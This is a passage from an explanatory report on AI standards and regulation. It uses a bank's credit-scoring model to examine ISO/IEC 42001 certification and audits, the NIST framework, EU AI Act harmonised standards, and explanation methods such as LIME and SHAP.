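|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions of AI terms and concepts | Every decision about its model |
| Overview or guidance | TR 24028 on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk, TS 6254 on explainability | Surveys of threats and methods, and advice on choosing between them | Which risks and methods matter |
| Quality model or measurement | ISO/IEC 25059, the 24029 series on robustness | Named qualities and ways to assess them | How good is good enough |
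| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for policies, assessments and audits | Its objectives and the risks it will accept |

None of these documents sets a threshold that a product must meet. The report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. ISO/IEC 25059 adds characteristics such as transparency and user controllability to an older model of software quality. The bank and its supplier could use the list of characteristics to write a contract, but they would have to set the required values themselves.

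The robustness series comes closest to the helmet test. Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which prove a statement about every input in a given range instead of testing a sample. The bank could ask for a proof that a change of up to 2 per cent in an applicant's stated income never changes her predicted risk by more than 0.01. The standard would help engineers set up the proof, but the bank would choose both numbers. Robustness is also only one quality among several, and the useless model that gives every applicant a predicted risk of 0.30 would pass any test of this kind because its output never changes.

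Testing standards are a growing part of the programme. SC 42 is developing a series, ISO/IEC 42119, on how to test AI systems. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a proposed part on generative AI, covering benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A shared method has some value even without a pass mark, because the bank can compare two suppliers' figures if both measure wrongful flags in the same way.

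### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the bank first decides the scope of its management system, meaning which parts of the organisation and which AI activities it will cover. A department can count as the "organisation", and "top management" then means the people who run it. The bank could therefore include its lending division and leave out the team that uses AI to detect fraud. Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.

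The bank must then carry out a risk assessment, in which it identifies what could go wrong with the credit model, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must also carry out an impact assessment of the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The two assessments can reach very different results, because wrongly refusing a loan loses the bank some interest but may leave the applicant without a home. SC 42 published separate guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025.

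The bank then chooses controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online reference page, lists the nine areas as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of the system, and third parties. The bank need not adopt all 38 controls but, as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex, it must write a Statement of Applicability that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a bank that built its own model might leave out a control on suppliers.

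The bank then has to run the system it has designed. It trains staff, keeps records, repeats the assessments and monitors performance, using measures it selects itself. Internal auditors, who may be employees or outsiders working for the bank, check whether the bank follows both the standard and its own rules. Managers review the results. When someone finds a nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement), the bank must deal with it and, where necessary, remove its cause.

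The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A bank with easy plans may therefore count as more effective than a bank with demanding plans that treats its applicants much better.

### The outside audit

Certification is optional. A bank that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which normally audits it in two stages. The auditors first read the bank's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit of part of the management system, and carry out a full reassessment before renewing the certificate.

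Certification bodies already had a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers their impartiality, competence and procedures. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. It mainly aims to ensure that auditors know enough about AI to judge what they are auditing, and that different certifiers reach similar conclusions from similar evidence. National accreditation bodies, which oversee certifiers, can use it to assess them. SC 42 published it in July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates came from auditors who had no final international rules specific to AI.

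At the bank, an auditor would expect to see the scope, the AI policy, both assessments and the Statement of Applicability. She might pick a few flagged applications and ask whether an officer reviewed them as the bank's procedure requires. She might also ask for the officers' training records, the latest monitoring report, and proof that somebody acted on the last internal audit.

Suppose the bank sets an objective of wrongly flagging no more than 16 per cent of the applicants who would repay. In its trial it wrongly flagged 15 per cent, which meets the target. The auditor confirms that the bank ran the trial, recorded the result and reported it to managers. The auditor finds nothing wrong, but nobody has checked whether the wrongful flags fall mostly on group A.

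A good auditor might well notice the gap. The impact assessment has to consider groups, and if the bank's policy promises equal treatment, failing to check for it could count as a nonconformity. But the bank might reply that it considered the question, could not lawfully collect the data, and accepted the remaining risk in writing. If its own criteria allow that, it can keep its certificate. The audit has still achieved more than the bank's fairness principle did, because a named manager has accepted the risk and can be asked to defend the decision, but it does not help the applicants in group A.

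### From a certified organisation to a trustworthy system

The introduction to the standard says that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", a modest claim that the procedure supports. The catalogue entry, where ISO sells the standard, makes the stronger claim that it "ensures ethical and responsible use of artificial intelligence". The same entry explains that the standard does not look at the details of specific AI applications, so it is hard to see how it could ensure that they are used ethically and responsibly.

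A certificate would justify relying on the credit model only if it covered the model, the audit was likely to catch failures, the bank had set the right targets, and good management produced a model that met them.

Several leading AI companies hold certificates, but a certificate may not cover all of a company's AI systems. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It does not cover Amazon's warehouse robots or the recommendations in its shop. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had a certificate, and Microsoft announced one in March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

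The scope matters even more to the companies' customers. If the bank builds its credit model on Bedrock, which gives businesses access to AI models over the internet, Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock. It provides no evidence about the bank's data, cut-off for flags or loan officers, which account for most of the risk to applicants.

An audit may miss a failure because auditors see only a sample of records on a few days a year, and the supplier could update the model the week after they leave. Auditors also depend on the companies they audit for their income. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how, for a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,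 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Certifiers of AI management systems work under impartiality rules and the supervision of accreditation bodies, so their reports may be more reliable than those of Gujarat's ordinary auditors. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The experiment also relied on a fixed limit and a physical reading that a second person could check, which are mostly missing from an audit under ISO/IEC 42001.

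The weakest step is judging whether the targets are right, because the bank sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. The 16 per cent limit on wrongful flags took no account of groups A and B, and a perfect audit would only have confirmed that the bank met it. The bank's objectives may also fall short of its legal duties. DQS, a certification company, tells customers that certification aligns their risk management with the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems and meets its documentation standards. Certification may well help a bank to prepare, but the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of the bank's objectives. European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, as SIST's *Information technology* (2026) shows, but they have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the Act requires.

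Older management standards provide some evidence on whether good management leads to good products. ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, have the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They were also more likely to report no injuries, although the study found no evidence of a change in total or average injury costs. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that among American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, those with ISO 14001 certificates complied better with the law.

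Both studies had to account for companies choosing whether to seek certification. Well-run companies may be more likely to do so, and matching or statistical modelling can only partly correct for this. The results still make it plausible that certification improves organisations somewhat on average. However, survival and wages are poor measures of product quality, and an average improvement across companies is weak evidence about one bank's model. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so there has been little time for similar studies of AI.

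Judging a product by its maker's management system can go badly wrong, as it did with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system, as EU law required, and made eight inspections between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. Meanwhile, the company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding this from the inspectors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to test the devices or to arrive unannounced, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. EU law now requires surprise inspections.

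Most certified companies do not commit fraud, so this case does not show that certificates are usually worthless. The missing evidence was a laboratory test of the gel from a few implants, which could have revealed what years of visits did not. At the bank, the equivalent would be for an outsider to run the model on past applications and count the wrongful flags in each group. An audit of the management system does not require this.

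### Can anything except the process be standardised?

Defenders of management standards can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that no single metric suits every AI system, so an international standard that set one would be wrong for most of its users. A hospital may accept many false alarms to miss fewer tumours, but a bank that flagged applicants as readily would refuse many who could repay. But all organisations can decide who is responsible, assess the risks, keep records and correct mistakes. A standard for these activities is also less likely to become outdated than a test designed for one kind of model.

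Raza and colleagues score AI systems on eight dimensions but set no default weights for combining the scores, because the right weights depend on the context. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) write in *Trustworthy AI* that improving each aspect of trustworthiness separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system, because the aspects interact. For instance, stronger privacy protection can make it harder to explain an output in detail. A system could therefore pass a set of separate tests and still be a poor choice for its task.

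The reply has less force against standards for particular uses. No single measure covers helmets, ladders and medicines either, but each has its own standards or tests. Raza and colleagues do set some limits for narrower questions. In their framework, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions in 20 per cent or more of test cases gets the lowest possible safety score, however well it performs otherwise. They acknowledge that the framework still needs validation in real settings, so the 20 per cent figure is a starting proposal, not an established boundary between safe and unsafe. A committee on credit scoring could start in the same way, by requiring a particular method for comparing wrongful flags between groups and publication of the result, while leaving the limit to national law.

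ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record its support for a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment committee to write guidance for schemes that assess AI systems themselves. SC 42 has since formed another joint group, with ISO's financial services committee, on AI in financial systems. Certifiers can also use ISO/IEC 42006 within a wider product certification scheme, where the management audit would support a test of the model rather than replace it.

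ISO/IEC 42001 contains no thresholds because the right metric depends on how a system is used. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it also undermines the claim that a certificate shows a system to be trustworthy, since somebody still has to examine how the system is used.

### The American framework

The best-known American alternative is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023 on the instructions of Congress. The framework is voluntary and free to download, and there is no certificate for following it. It describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including validity, security, transparency and fairness, and divides risk management into four functions. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025)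 lists these as govern, map, measure and manage.

To govern, the bank would make risk management part of its policies and culture. To map, it would find out who could be harmed by the credit model and how. It would then choose ways to measure those risks, and put money and staff into managing the most serious ones. The content overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST likewise leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The main difference is that a bank can announce that it follows the NIST framework without any outsider having looked at its work, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that at least an auditor has.

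In July 2024, NIST added a companion document on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework. It lists twelve risks and suggests actions for each. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A government can change its own agency's framework much faster than it can change an international standard, which needs the votes of dozens of countries.

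Voluntary frameworks can also acquire legal force. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI document or another recognised risk management framework. A company may therefore gain legal protection by following a framework that sets no limit on how often its system can be wrong.

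## European standards that carry legal weight

In the European Union, a company can use a technical standard to show that its product obeys the law. Since 1985, EU legislators have set broad safety requirements for goods such as toys and machinery, and standards bodies have worked out the technical details. The AI Act, published in July 2024, applies the same method to AI, so standards committees now help decide what a legal duty of accuracy or human oversight means in practice.

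### From ethical aims to legal duties

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that protects the safety of those products can count as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, border control and assessing people's creditworthiness, which is what the bank's model does.

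The Act's preamble cites the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and most of their seven requirements reappear as duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. A provider must manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical records, write instructions for users and make human oversight possible. The main exception is environmental well-being, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary codes. A bank that builds its own model is both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If it breaches these duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

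An applicant therefore has legal protection that the guidelines did not provide. But most of the duties specify a result without a method or a number, and standards are supposed to supply those.

### How a standard gains legal force

The process starts when the Commission requests a standard. For AI, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, which had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's experts write a draft, outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then assesses the text against the law and its own request. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

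Citation gives the standard its legal force, called a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system that conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The bank does not have to follow a harmonised standard, but if it doesn't, it must show some other way that its model complies. If it does follow the standard, the model is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why that is wrong. The presumption covers only the duties in the standard. An authority can order changes to a compliant system that still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

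The provider of a credit model carries out the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration, so no outsider has to check the model before the bank uses it. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The bank would therefore gain the presumption of conformity based on its own finding that it had followed the standard. An authority might not examine that finding until somebody complained.

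### Accuracy and robustness in three texts

The 2019 guidelines described accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, predictions or decisions. Where developers could not avoid occasional errors, the expert group wanted the system to indicate how likely they were. The group included resistance to attack and a fallback plan for when things go wrong under robustness. The guidelines gave no measure of accuracy and set no minimum level.

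Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

Suppose the bank's developers declare an accuracy of 70 per cent, meaning the share of applicants the model classifies correctly. A model that flagged nobody would do equally well, because 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants would repay. That model would be right about 60 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, even though it treated everyone alike. The bank would have declared a metric and a level, but Article 15 does not settle whether either is appropriate. Article 13, on transparency, requires figures for particular groups only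 "when appropriate".

In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission defined accuracy as how well a system performs the task its developers designed it for, which is broader than the share of correct answers. It also asked for tools and metrics for particular kinds of system, where the committee could justify them.

JTC 21 is covering accuracy and robustness in the second part of a draft "trustworthiness framework". The European Commission reviewed all the committee's drafts in February 2025 and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. Its reviewers used a checklist under which a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should have reproducible tests.

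It is hard to set a minimum performance level in one standard that must apply to exam marking, border control and credit scoring. The standard could require a bank to justify its metric, test the model on recent applicants and report the results for each group. A minimum for credit models would probably have to come from a more specialised standard, a financial regulator or the bank itself.

### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

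The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the Act, so JTC 21 began work while legislators were still changing the text. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records, in a timeline last updated in October 2026, that the Commission revised the request that June and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

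The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was worried about the delay but had no plans to write these specifications. It was considering guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

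Legislators then postponed the duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The amending regulation moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The official text of the European Parliament and Council (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Secondary sources disagree about the adoption date, and Parliament's own research service gives 29 May 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the bank would have had to comply.

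Some applicants may wait much longer for protection. If the bank starts using its model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply until it makes a significant change to the model's design. This gives the bank a reason to keep an old model unchanged even when a redesign would make it fairer. Banks regularly update their credit models, so when applicants gain protection will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

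The amendment also changed what some organisations may or must do:

- **Data on ethnicity, religion and other sensitive traits.** The original Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The organisation must show that no other data would do, restrict access and delete the data afterwards. A bank would now find it harder to argue that privacy law prevents it from checking for ethnic bias.
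- **Staff knowledge.** Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. A bank could offer its loan officers a course without finding out whether they had learned when to doubt a flag.
- **Prohibited uses.** The amendment bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and those for making child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that readily produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

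### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

JTC 21's first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October.

EN 18286 sets requirements for how providers of AI systems govern and document their work and control a system throughout its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. A provider that conforms to the standard gains a presumption that its quality management meets Article 17, but not that its system is accurate enough for Article 15 or that its training data meet Article 10.

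The standard may change little for a bank that builds its own model, although CEN-CENELEC claims in its announcement that it "changes everything". Article 17 treats financial institutions as having met most of the quality management duty if they follow EU financial rules on internal governance. Only the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting apply to them in full. The standard matters more to a software company that sells credit models to banks.

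ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management while the Commission was waiting for this standard, and adopting it would have saved time. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for an organisation, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A bank could count an unexpectedly profitable group of borrowers as a risk in ISO's sense, but under the Act, risk means the harm that the bank's model might do to people.

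EN 18286 fixes that mismatch, but it is still a standard for organisations. According to the Commission's checklist, requirements on the design and properties of products are generally preferable to requirements on a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard could hardly meet that preference, because Article 17 imposes a duty on the company.

### Standards still in draft

In October 2026, European Parliament Research reported that all the other standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems were still in development. Most concern the system or its data, although JTC 21 has combined some subjects in one draft.

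| Subject still in draft | Article of the Act | What a standard could settle at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of datasets | 10 | How to check that past borrowers resemble today's applicants |
| Bias | 10 | How to compare wrongful flags in groups A and B |
| Logging | 12 | What the software must record about each flag |
| Transparency to users | 13 | Which error rates the instructions must give loan officers |
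| Human oversight | 14 | What an officer needs in order to question or overrule a flag |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | How to choose metrics and test the model in changed conditions |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | How to protect the model and its training data from tampering |

Two further drafts, on risk management and conformity assessment, deal mostly with what the provider does.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, and instead pointed their developers to a code of practice. Following the code can help a developer show compliance, but it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

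### Who should decide?

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the EU makes AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out who the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

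The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about defective stone under an Irish youth centre, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024, in a case about access to toy safety standards, it found that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that they should be drafted as openly as people expect laws to be.

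The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission's reading of the judgment is reasonable, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the main choices have been made. People can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but the enquiry reveals little about who argued for which wording.

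The two sides disagree about industry's influence, and outsiders cannot check the facts in dispute. The Commission told the Ombudsman that JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Yet the Commission cited a survey, launched within the committee in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A count of experts also can't show who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

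The defenders have other arguments besides that survey. Turning a law into technical tests takes expertise, much of it in industry, and companies will have to use the tests. National standards bodies vote on standards, so a company cannot get one adopted just by filling a working group with its staff. Once the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it.

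Public-interest groups also take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. An association of small businesses chairs the group responsible for risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the committee's work for outsiders. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, which has to cover every subject from toys to AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

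The Commission is supposed to provide a public check on the committee. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen took part in the 2025 review of the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it says it cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that complies. When the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, many different technical choices could comply.

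In April, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission whether it had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). She found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, which is summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she also encouraged it to use its existing means to make their procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, so the decision gives critics no right to greater openness.

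The argument from expertise is strongest for questions of measurement. Engineers and statisticians know better than most legislators how to estimate the rate of wrongful flags in each group and how many applicants they need for a reliable estimate. But they have no special authority to decide whether a rate of 30 per cent in group A is acceptable when the rate in group B is below 4 per cent. A committee that set a limit would be making a political choice for the whole EU. If it set no limit, the bank would make the choice first, and a regulator or court might review it only after the bank had refused people loans.

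## Explanation methods: what they compute and whether they are faithful

A bank that refuses an applicant can explain the decision by using a model simple enough for people to read, or by computing an explanation of a complex model's output afterwards. The computed explanation may sound reasonable but be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what actually produced the output. A faithful explanation can show that the model relied on a bad reason, such as the applicant's postcode.

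### Readable models and added explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a readable model that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A machine learning algorithm chose the model's five items and the points for each. A person gets one point for having at least two earlier arrests and another for being between 18 and 24 on release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The other two items also concern earlier arrests. A person released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 per cent. Anyone can check the score by adding up the points.

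Nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights or the combined votes of 1,000 decision trees in this way, so researchers call such models black boxes. To explain them, developers usually run a second procedure that summarises how the outputs depend on the inputs.

Some explanations cover a single output, for example by attributing an applicant's flag mostly to her debts, while others describe how the whole model treats applicants in general. The two can differ, because income could matter most across all 2,000 applicants but hardly affect the result for someone with a long record of missed payments. The prisoner scorecard provides both, since its list of points is the whole model and adding up a prisoner's points explains that prisoner's result.

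The best-known research programme on the subject was Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy high, and to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage them. Some teams redesigned neural networks to learn features that people could recognise, some built models with a readable structure, and others inferred a simpler model from a black box's inputs and outputs. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart in which the more accurate kinds of model were harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no scale on either axis.

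### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

One of the most widely used methods for explaining single outputs is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. At the bank it would work roughly as follows:

1. Describe the applicant as a list of components that a person can understand, such as high debt, two missed payments and a rented home.
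2. Create several thousand variations of her application by switching off random components, for example by replacing her debt with a typical one.
3. Run the bank's model on each variation and record the predicted risk.
4. Give each variation a weight according to how closely it resembles her real application.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded risks. It adds up a number for each component, uses only a few components, and fits the closest variations best.
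6. Present those numbers as the explanation. A positive number means that the component raises her predicted risk.

LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly $g$ matches the bank's model $f$ on variations near applicant $x$, with $\pi_x$ giving closer variations more weight. The second term penalises complexity, because an officer could not use an explanation with hundreds of components.

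Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right 94 per cent of the time on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The model would probably have failed on posts from anywhere else, which no one could have told from the accuracy figure.

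LIME's explanations hold only near the case in question. If a factor's effect on the bank model's output changes sharply even among applicants very similar to this one, no short sum will describe the model well. An explanation can also be built from the wrong components. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where listing the patches of the image that mattered would not explain the label. LIME can measure how well its simple model fits the variations, and a careful developer would report that figure with the explanation.

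### SHAP: dividing the credit

SHAP is another feature attribution method, meaning it gives each input a share of the credit for an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average.

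The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the risk we would expect the model to predict for someone if we knew only the inputs in $S$. The bracket measures how much that expectation changes when we also learn input $i$. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which we could learn the inputs.

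Suppose the bank's model uses only debt and missed payments, and predicts a risk of 0.80 for an applicant. If we know nothing about her, the expected risk is the overall average, 0.30. It is 0.50 if we know only her debt and 0.40 if we know only her missed payments.

| Order of learning | Change due to debt | Change due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
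| Missed payments first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Debt gets 0.30 and missed payments get 0.20, which add up to the 0.50 rise from the average to her predicted risk. The order matters because the inputs interact. Her missed payments raise the expected risk more once we know about her debt.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Exact calculation is often impractical, because a model with 20 inputs has more than a million subsets of inputs. Developers therefore use a sample of these subsets and usually fill in the "unknown" inputs with values from other people. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years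 of credit history, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them.

The shares also depend on the comparison population. Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with other people it has refused, most of whom have heavy debts. The expected risk might then be 0.60 if nothing about her is known, 0.65 if only her debt is known and 0.75 if only her missed payments are known.

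| Comparison population | Starting risk | Share of debt | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Refused applicants | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The model, the applicant and the predicted risk are unchanged, but the main reason is now missed payments. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why her risk is higher than an average applicant's, and the second why it is higher than a typical refused applicant's. A bank that told her only that debt was the main reason would hide its choice of comparison from her.

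An input the model never uses can also receive a share, because learning its value may change what we expect about the inputs the model does use. Rudin describes a similar problem with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history in a more complicated way than the simpler model allowed, without using race. Even if she is right, the scores could be much worse for one group, but a developer trying to fix them would need to know which inputs to change.

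### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Researchers check explanation methods with tests that an unfaithful method should fail, because they have no list of the true reasons for a neural network's outputs to compare explanations against. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents such tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model.

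The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change completely. The second test compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. For the bank, the second test would mean retraining the credit model on repayment records assigned to the wrong people. If the explanations still gave the same reasons, they could not be describing what the original model had learned about default.

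Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps after the researchers had randomised the whole network. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, because its maps still looked convincing even though the parts that counted for and against the label had changed. People who judged the explanations by eye could easily have missed the problem.

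A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depend on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Failing the original test therefore does not prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method is faithful, because an explanation can change with the model and still give the wrong reasons for its output.

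### When methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against it under another.

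The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which contains 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants, than on a dataset about criminal defendants with seven facts per person. They disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models. They disagreed most on a model that classified news articles, where, for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of the most important words had the same rank in both explanations.

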